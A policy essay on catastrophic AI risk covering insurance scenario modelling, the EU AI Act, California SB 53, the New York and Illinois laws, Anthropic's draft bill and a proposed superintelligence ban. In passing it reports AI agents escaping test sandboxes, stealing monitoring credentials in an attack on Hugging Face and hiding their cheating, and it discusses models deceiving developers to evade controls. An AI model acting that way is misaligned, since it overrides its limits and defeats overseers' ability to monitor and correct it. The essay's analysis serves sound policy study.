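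Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers and the underwriters apart because a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. Someone who has spent a month writing a scenario about the end of the world is badly placed to judge its likelihood, whereas an underwriter reading it for the first time may put the frequency close to zero. Detail also shows where someone could interrupt the chain of events. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to find a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A developer that monitors for such requests could alert the authorities, who could then watch laboratories and warn the transit system.

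In its simplest form, the model multiplies each event's yearly frequency by its average loss and adds up the results. The figures here are invented.

| Event | Class | Yearly frequency | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update disrupts business customers | Observed | 1 in 2 | $200 million | $100 million |
| A widely used model corrupts hospital records | Imagined | 1 in 50 | $10 billion | $200 million |
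| AI-aided hackers black out a whole region | Imagined | 1 in 500 | $100 billion | $200 million |

An analyst who looks only at history expects to lose $100 million a year, and one who includes the scenarios expects $500 million. Carpenter and colleagues also allow for an analyst who doesn't study scenarios systematically but picks up a fraction π of the imagined risk anyway, from novels or the news, for instance. That analyst's estimate falls short by

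(1 − π) × frequency × average loss,

added up over the imagined events. If π is a quarter, the shortfall is $300 million.

The scenarios multiply the expected loss by five, but they increase the spread of losses far more, and the spread determines how much capital an insurer needs. If each event always costs its average loss and events occur independently, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $140 million for the observed event alone and about $4.7 billion for all three, more than 30 times as much.

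Each round costs money, so the agency should continue only while the next scenario is worth more than it costs to write and price. A scenario's value includes better estimates and any precautions it suggests. The agency's advantage over casual observers is greatest in the early rounds and may shrink as those observers learn to see the same dangers.

### What the scenarios can't supply

The calculated shortfall is less impressive than it looks, because Carpenter and colleagues measure it against the underwriters' own estimates. They assume that errors in the estimated losses cancel out on average, but admit that they can't check this without a real catastrophe. If the true frequency of the hospital disaster were 1 in 5,000 a year, the true expected loss from all three events would be $302 million. The casual analyst, who noticed only a quarter of the imagined risk and estimated $200 million,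 would then be closer than the systematic analyst, who estimated $500 million. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that overanxious underwriters could lead a regulator to restrict AI without good reason.

The terrorism exercise is also only a partial precedent, because insurers estimate what the Atlanta bomb would cost but not how likely it is. Likelihood is harder to estimate, and the detail that helps with the cost makes it harder still. A bomb on that exact corner at that exact hour has practically no chance of happening, so an underwriter has to decide how many similar attacks the scenario represents. If two scenarios represent some of the same attacks, adding their expected losses counts those attacks twice.

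The estimate omits events that nobody has imagined, however many rounds the agency completes, and new technology keeps adding to them. Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst with a long list of scenarios may become overconfident about what is missing from it. They recommend diverse teams because the scenario writers may also keep producing variations on familiar disasters. The model excludes gradual harm by design, so it would miss the slow weakening of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes.

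Publishing the scenarios is also risky. Criminals can read them, and an AI system working against its developers might choose an action because it isn't on the list. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although insurers and governments would then find it harder to learn from each other.

The basic model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently, but real attacks may come in a series once somebody finds a new weakness, and a power failure can spread to banks and transport. Carpenter and colleagues say the model can be adapted for this. For an insurer, though, the main problem is that losses are linked, and better probabilities alone wouldn't solve it. In the pooling example, the insurer knew the exact chance of the shared fault and still needed $9.9 billion. Scenarios could help more by showing how large such a loss might be. Insurers need to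 know this to set their limits, and governments need to know it to decide how much of the rest to cover.

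## How the European Union and American states define catastrophic AI risk in law

The European Union and three American states have defined catastrophic AI risk in law, and they already regulate large-scale harm separately from harm to one person. The EU has one set of duties for AI systems that affect individuals and another for the most capable general-purpose models. In California, New York and Illinois, laws for developers of the most advanced models cover only catastrophes and leave single injuries to the courts and other statutes.

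### The EU's two sets of duties

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Its duties concerning harm to individuals mostly apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores people for credit. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must estimate those risks, reduce them by design where it can, add safeguards against the rest, and inform and train users. It must repeat the process as real use produces new evidence.

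Suppose a hiring program marks down applicants with career gaps, which affects more women than men. The provider should look for this bias before selling the program, correct it, tell employers about any that remains and keep checking the results. These steps all concern the program's effects on the people it assesses, and Article 9 doesn't require a separate estimate of how many people one fault could harm at once.

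For general-purpose models, the Act adds the idea of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the developer to the firms that build on the model and their customers. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm doesn't have to happen all at once.

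The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

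A serious incident, by contrast, can involve just one person. Article 3 defines it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's definition is similar. Providers of high-risk systems must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died.

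The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for most duties on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The EU's rules for large-scale harm therefore apply before most of its rules for high-risk systems.

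### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that meets all of several conditions.

| Condition | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | The risk is "foreseeable and material" |
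| Contribution | The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm |
| Size | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion |
| Concentration | The harm arises from a single incident |
| Pathway | The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user |

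SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share value doesn't count as a loss of property.

The phrase "arising from a single incident" probably applies to deaths as well as property damage, although the definition's long sentence could be read very literally as applying it only to property damage. The list of pathways is attached to the same phrase, so on the literal reading the list would not limit which deaths count. A developer would then have to consider any foreseeable way that its model could contribute to 51 deaths, which the legislature is unlikely to have meant. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI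 With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the single-incident condition to deaths too.

Legislators debated the threshold. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version of the bill that set it at more than 100 people and would have required outside audits from 2030. The final law sets a lower threshold, close to the British benchmark of 50 deaths for chemical sites, but does not require audits.

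Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of its catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This last requirement matters because OpenAI's models escaped before release.

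Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in this group. The law gives the state no power to stop a release. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that its main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and relies on disclosure to reveal how well those practices work.

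### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk with the same thresholds and pathways as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical". The laws differ more in how quickly the state learns of an incident and who checks the company.

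| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
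| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate there and to share the cost of running the new office. The state's maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation.

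Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An independent audit is better than relying on a company's word, but the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, so a company could pass with a framework that tolerates too much risk.

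### Proposals to let governments stop a model

On 18 November 2026 California released recommendations that go much further than SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It would also widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

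A power to shut down a model suits unforeseen events because officials can use it without having predicted the cause. But the law has to define an emergency. If officials had to wait until 50 people had died, they would act too late to stop many attacks. Allowing a shutdown whenever a model escapes a test environment, however, might expose companies to frequent shutdowns over minor faults.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic would let AI development continue unless the government could prove a specific danger, unlike the federal bill to ban superintelligence. On 16 October, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than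 $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Commerce would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington before it could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. No other federal agency could suspend these activities, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

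Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argues that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, and could forestall stronger regulation. Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies", but said after the backlash that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

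A hearing before a judge would usefully protect a developer from an official who wanted to punish it for political reasons. The requirement of imminence is harder to defend. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of helping someone kill 60 people next week, while another has a 10% chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million within five years. The expected toll is 30 deaths for the first model and 100,000 for the second, but only the first threat is clearly imminent. By the time the pandemic was imminent, someone might have stolen the model, and a court order would not retrieve the copies.

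### Three invented events

Three hypothetical events illustrate how the definitions work. Each involves a chatbot advanced enough to be covered by all of these laws. In the first, the chatbot tells a man to double his dose of a heart drug, and he dies. In the second, it gives similar advice to 60 people in separate conversations over a year, and they all die. In the third, a group uses the chatbot to make a nerve agent and kills 60 people in a single attack.

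| Event | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death from bad medical advice | Serious incident | Not a catastrophic risk | No power to block the model |
| 60 deaths over a year in separate conversations | 60 serious incidents, and arguably a systemic risk | Not a catastrophic risk | No power to block the model |
| 60 deaths in one nerve-agent attack | Serious incident and systemic risk | Catastrophic risk, if foreseeable and material | No power to block the model, because the weapon is chemical |

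In the EU, the chatbot's developer would have to report the man's death as a serious incident if it learned that the chatbot's advice had contributed. In the United States, his family could sue, as the Raines did. SB 53 preserves that option because its duties add to those in other laws and don't limit anyone's existing rights.

The 60 separate deaths exceed California's threshold of 50 but do not meet the single-incident condition. They also do not meet the pathway condition, which excludes more cases. Even if all 60 people died on the same afternoon, the case would fall outside SB 53, because bad medical advice involves no weapon, no autonomous crime and no evasion of control. The corrupted update in the first section, which injures 50,000 people in a week, falls outside SB 53 for the same reason. It is a collective disaster by ordinary standards, but it would not count as one under the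 three state laws on catastrophic AI risk.

EU law could more easily cover scattered deaths caused by a model's bad advice, because they harm public health and a widely used model spreads the same advice at scale. But the wording leaves open whether this risk is "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. The developer could argue that it is not, since much weaker chatbots also give bad advice. Regulators could answer that people act on the advice because the model is so capable and usually right.

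The EU Act also defines a "widespread infringement", which includes conduct by a single company that breaks an EU law protecting individuals, harms their collective interests and occurs concurrently in at least three member states. This definition fits scattered harm with a common cause better than any American one, but someone would first have to show that the medical advice was unlawful.

The American laws are meant to cover events like the nerve-agent attack, but the developer could avoid them if the chatbot had only repeated what was already in a public textbook. Anthropic's draft, as published, would not let the government block the model, because it lists only biological weapons. If the group had used a pathogen instead, a judge could have blocked the model beforehand, but only with evidence that an attack was imminent.

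### A size without a probability

The three American states' definitions set a minimum size for a catastrophe, but no numerical probability above which a developer has to act. The word "material" presumably excludes very remote possibilities.

Suppose two developers each estimate that their model adds 1 in 2,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than 50 people. One treats the risk as material and adds safeguards, while the other decides it is too small to matter. At a British chemical site, an accident of that size and frequency would be intolerable, because the limit is 1 in 5,000 a year. California's regulator has no such limit, so it would struggle to show that the second developer had made a mistake.

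SB 53 lets companies choose the thresholds in their frameworks. A company violates the law if it ignores its own threshold, but not if it sets the threshold too high, so a company that promises less takes on less legal risk. EU law has a similar gap. Article 9 requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be acceptable but sets no numerical limit, and signatories to the Code of Practice set their own criteria for systemic risk.

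Legislators had a reason not to set a numerical threshold, since estimates of AI risk are still too weak to decide most close cases. They could still require each developer to publish the probability it treats as material. Regulators could then see if one company tolerated a hundred times as much risk as another and ask it to explain why, even if nobody had agreed on the right threshold.

### What foreseeability leaves out

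The EU and American state laws both rely on what a developer could reasonably foresee. In negligence cases, courts generally ask only whether the type of harm was foreseeable. If they read SB 53 the same way, a developer would not be excused because an escaped model took an unexpected route.

The EU definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is slightly broader than the one in Guide 51. It covers uses that may result from foreseeable human behaviour and also from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". A company that sells an AI assistant for booking appointments should therefore consider that another company's assistant might send it false or manipulative messages. This addition looks wise now that hundreds of OpenAI's agents have worked together across separate sandboxes.

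A duty to assess foreseeable risks can't cover events that surprise even a careful developer. Incident reporting can, because it begins with harm that has already happened. Under the EU's definition, a death that a model contributed to is a serious incident whether or not anyone could have predicted how it would happen.

California's version is weaker because part of the foreseeability test carries over into it. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

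- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

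If a model killed 60 people in a way that no reasonable inquiry would have predicted, the developer could argue that no "catastrophic risk" had materialised, because the law defines such a risk as a foreseeable one. A court might reject that argument, and the developer would have to report the deaths anyway if it had lost control of the model. The legislature could easily close the loophole by defining a reportable incident by the harm alone.

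Near misses are a bigger gap, because only deception can make an event reportable before anyone suffers harm. OpenAI's September escape caused no known harm, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agent had deceived the company in the way the law describes. Even July's attack on Hugging Face may not have triggered the duty to report, since it led to no reported deaths or injuries and no known billion-dollar loss. A lawyer might argue that the agents' theft of monitoring credentials was deceptive, but a law meant to reveal emerging dangers shouldn't depend on that argument.

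SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly than its reporting rules do, so that the theft of a model's weights counts even if it causes only property damage. A developer has no duty to report such a theft to the Office of Emergency Services, but an employee who assesses the risk of these incidents may have legal protection for reporting it to the attorney general.

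Other companies can also learn only a limited amount from the reports. California exempts them from public records requests, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information each year. A developer that could repeat another's mistake needs to know which safeguard failed, and a yearly total doesn't show that, though secrecy is sensible while attackers can still exploit the weakness. *Trust but Verify* lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

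### Harm from several models, each below the threshold

The American definitions concern an incident involving "a frontier model". If several models contribute to one attack, each developer may still be responsible, because its model only has to contribute materially. But an attacker could ask one model about equipment, another about ingredients and a third about how to spread the result. Each answer might fall short of expert-level help, even though the answers together would provide it.

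Probabilities can add up in the same way. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their model will enable an attack that kills more than 50 people. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such attack is

1 − (999/1,000)^10 ≈ 1/100.

Each company might honestly describe its own risk as immaterial, even though the public faces ten times that risk from all of them combined. Under a law that assesses developers separately, nobody is responsible for noticing the combined risk.

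The computing power thresholds also apply to each model separately. If a business linked five models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would cover none of them, although it would cover a single model trained with twice that number. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover all five, but each developer would still have separate duties.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis (2024) concerns harms that are even harder to fit into these laws, because they come from many systems and may involve no single incident. If six companies' chatbots each contributed to ten of the 60 scattered deaths, no company would see more than a sixth of them. A stock market crash that many trading agents caused together could also fall outside SB 53, since losses in share value don't count.

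A regulator could find some of these patterns by comparing reports from different companies. The state offices in California, New York and Illinois are well placed to do this because every covered developer reports to them. But they would currently see few of the small harms that make up a pattern, because developers don't have to report them. The EU may do better, because a single death can count as a serious incident there.

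### The case for a narrow trigger

Supporters of SB 53 see its narrowness as a strength, as the title of the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* suggests. A company can tell whether the law applies from its revenue and the number of operations used in training, so a small startup doesn't need a lawyer to find out. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and accepted that it might have to extend the law to them later.

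A narrow law like SB 53 also leaves other harms to other laws. California has separate laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes and fraud, and victims can still sue for negligence or a defective product. If SB 53 covered every harm, a safety team trying to prevent a biological attack might spend much of its time documenting minor complaints.

The timetables partly support this argument. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. The EU adopted much broader duties for high-risk systems in 2024, but most of them won't apply until at least December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

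The argument is strongest for the single death, where a court can examine the conversation and compensate the family. It is weaker for the 60 scattered deaths if the chatbot's influence is visible only in statistics, because the families may be unable to prove their cases. Existing law is also a poor substitute when it comes to the corrupted update, because the victims could sue afterwards, but nothing in SB 53 would have made the developer prepare for so many injuries in one week.

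The yearly review that SB 53 requires is also too narrow. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. It doesn't have to consider the definition of catastrophic risk, so the computing limit may keep up with the technology while the list of pathways stays as it was in 2025.

California could keep the narrow definition for the expensive duties and use a wider one for reporting. For example, it could require large developers to report any single fault that seriously injures ten or more people, and any escape from a test environment, even if it does no harm. That would cover the corrupted update and OpenAI's September escape. Large developers would have to do little more than write the reports, and small companies would have no new duties.

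## The proposed ban on superintelligence: disasters that allow no recovery

The EU and the three American states let companies build the most advanced models if they assess and report the dangers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed banning superintelligent AI altogether. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act rests on the idea that some disasters leave nobody able to recover, and that governments must therefore prevent them.

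### What the bill would outlaw and pause

The bill would make it illegal to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines this as either a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or "disempowerment". The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as today's best models arguably do, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

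A separate pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause has no fixed end date, so an administration could prolong it indefinitely by leaving department posts empty.

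Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face and earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work that became too dangerous. It said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. OpenAI had by then paused some training for two weeks, which the sponsors evidently thought was too little.

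The bill has not become law and will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed it.

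### The "precursor" list

The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that current models already have some of these traits.

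The evidence supports Reason's objection. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents behind the July attack tried to hide their cheating. The bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but its ban on precursors covers possession and internal use, so a company might break the law by keeping an existing model on its servers.

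Reason also makes a weaker objection, that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of what they have done. Laws against owning nerve agents work the same way, because punishing someone after an attack comes too late for the victims. But the bill also penalizes reckless violations, so engineers would need to know in advance which models are illegal. "Deceiving humans" is a poor guide, since even weak chatbots sometimes do it. A better list would set a measured level for each trait, derived from a model of how that trait leads to disaster, as Koessler and colleagues propose for capability thresholds.

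### Ordinary safety rules need survivors

Most safety rules improve through failure. Waymo changed how its cars handle dark traffic signals after they blocked streets in San Francisco, and OpenAI disconnected frontier training from the internet after its models had escaped. After an unrecoverable disaster, nobody would be left to make such changes. Near misses and smaller failures can't fully replace the experience of such a disaster, because they give little idea of how much damage a far more capable model would do.

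The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, doubts that there will be much chance to learn from accidents. *The Problem* (2024) presents the view of MIRI's researchers that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would cause an unprecedented catastrophe. Rapid progress would make learning even harder. GovAI warns of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors and compress years of progress into months. A regulator that took a year to write a rule after each accident would then be regulating models that developers had long since replaced.

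Compensation fails too, because no company or insurer could pay for such a loss and perhaps nobody would be left to make a claim. If the disaster were permanent disempowerment, the victims would be alive, but whoever had taken power would also control the courts.

Ordinary rules also weigh gains against losses, which works when a society can take the same gamble many times. A regulator can tolerate a rare fatal accident at a chemical plant partly because thousands of other plants keep producing fertiliser and medicines. There is only one human civilisation, so an average over many trials can mislead. If a technology made the world 10% richer every year but also had a 1% chance each year of destroying it, the average outcome after a century would be about 5,000 times today's wealth, counting a destroyed world as zero. The chance that the world survived the century would be only about 37%.

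The slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes could also end in an unrecoverable loss, but it would leave more time to notice and correct the damage than a sudden disaster would.

### Getting through a century

The 37% comes from multiplying together the chances of surviving each year. If the yearly probability of an unrecoverable disaster is p, then

chance of surviving t years = (1 − p)^t.

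| Yearly probability | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A town with a 1% yearly chance of flooding faces the same odds of staying dry for a century, but it can rebuild after each flood.

The table assumes the annual risk stays constant. Ten years at 1% followed by complete safety would leave about a 90% chance of survival, the same as a century at 0.1%. If the risk began at 1% and halved every decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%. A short dangerous period can therefore be survivable, and a pause is useful if it makes the risk lower when work resumes.

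A safety rule that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% would raise the chance of surviving the century from 37% to 90%, so this arithmetic does not require a ban. But from experience alone, it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to establish with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 0.1%. Developers would need some other proof that a system was safe before they ran it, and so far they have none for models like today's.

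### The people who would never live

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war, much as participants in later surveys did. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction could cut off nearly all of its possible history.

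The philosopher Toby Ord extended this argument in *The Precipice* (2020) to any existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent tyranny would count even if billions survived, and the bill's reference to "disempowerment" covers similar outcomes. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years, which corresponds to the 0.1% row in the table.

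At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, another million years of humanity would add 130 trillion people, some 16,000 times as many as are alive now. Not everyone agrees that people who never exist have lost anything, and a contractualist would say that none of them has a personal complaint.

But the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on future people. A 0.1% yearly chance of killing eight billion people means an expected eight million deaths a year, about as many as smoking causes. Future generations matter more to how much people alive today should sacrifice to reduce an already small risk.

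### Can the expected loss be infinite?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the expected loss from an extreme event may have no upper limit. He was writing about climate change, but his "dismal theorem" also applies to other risks when extreme outcomes are not rare enough to offset how bad they are.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Let the harm from a disaster be 1 divided by the share of consumption that people have left, so that each further halving doubles the harm. Suppose that a disaster leaving a half has a probability of 1 in 100, one leaving a quarter 1 in 200, one leaving an eighth 1 in 400, and so on. The expected harm is then

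2/100 + 4/200 + 8/400 + … = 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 + …,

which grows without limit. If each disaster were only a quarter as likely as the one before, the terms would shrink by half each time and add up to just 0.04. Weitzman thought ignorance could lead to the infinite sum, because an analyst who has observed few extreme events has no good reason to treat still larger ones as vanishingly rare.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Extremes must be too common, and harm must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should pay almost any price to remove a minute chance of a fatal asteroid strike, which no society does. If the harm stops at some maximum, the expected loss is finite. In the example, the expected loss is 0.2 if the halvings stop after ten and 0.4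 if they stop after twenty.

Nordhaus is right that the loss need not be infinite, but the total doubles when the assumed stopping point moves from ten halvings to twenty, and no data can establish the correct stopping point. A regulator should therefore be wary of any single figure for the expected loss from superintelligence, including a reassuring one.

### What 272 experts expect

The case for a ban is stronger if the probability of disaster is a few per cent than if it is one in a trillion. There are no past cases from which to estimate this probability, so researchers have to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. The panel of 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025.

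The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and, for each one, divided the probability among five levels of severity for the five years to late 2030. The top level, catastrophic harm, meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of reaching that level. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%, and competition between developers was also among the highest, at 16.6%.

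The experts expected practical safety measures to reduce the risks, but even with those measures they put the probability of catastrophe above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Neither of the study's two scenarios included a ban, so the study can't show whether the experts think a ban would work better.

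A catastrophe in this study is usually one that society could recover from, as it did from the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed several million people, and Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion in damage. The 21.5% figure is therefore too high to use in the survival formula as the chance of losing everything. A closer figure is the roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, an estimate Saeri and colleagues cite from an earlier forecasting tournament. Spread over the rest of the century, that is about 0.04% a year.

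The 24 probabilities can't be added up either, because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85% if the 18 risks with probabilities of 10% or more were independent, but it could be as low as 21.5% if the categories all described the same event.

Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion. Asking ten times as many experts would narrow the interval but might not bring it closer to the truth. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part, and the panel answered before the escapes of 2026.

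Expert judgement is still useful for events that have never occurred. It can help rank dangers, show why experts disagree, and establish that informed people don't regard a risk as negligible. Some of these forecasts can also be tested in 2030, because a disaster that killed a million people would leave survivors and records, whereas no one would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction.

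### Precaution and its limits

A broad precautionary principle would forbid any activity that might cause serious harm until someone proved it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that tests a drug for longer may lose patients who needed it. Banning superintelligence could similarly prevent cures for diseases or let another country build it first.

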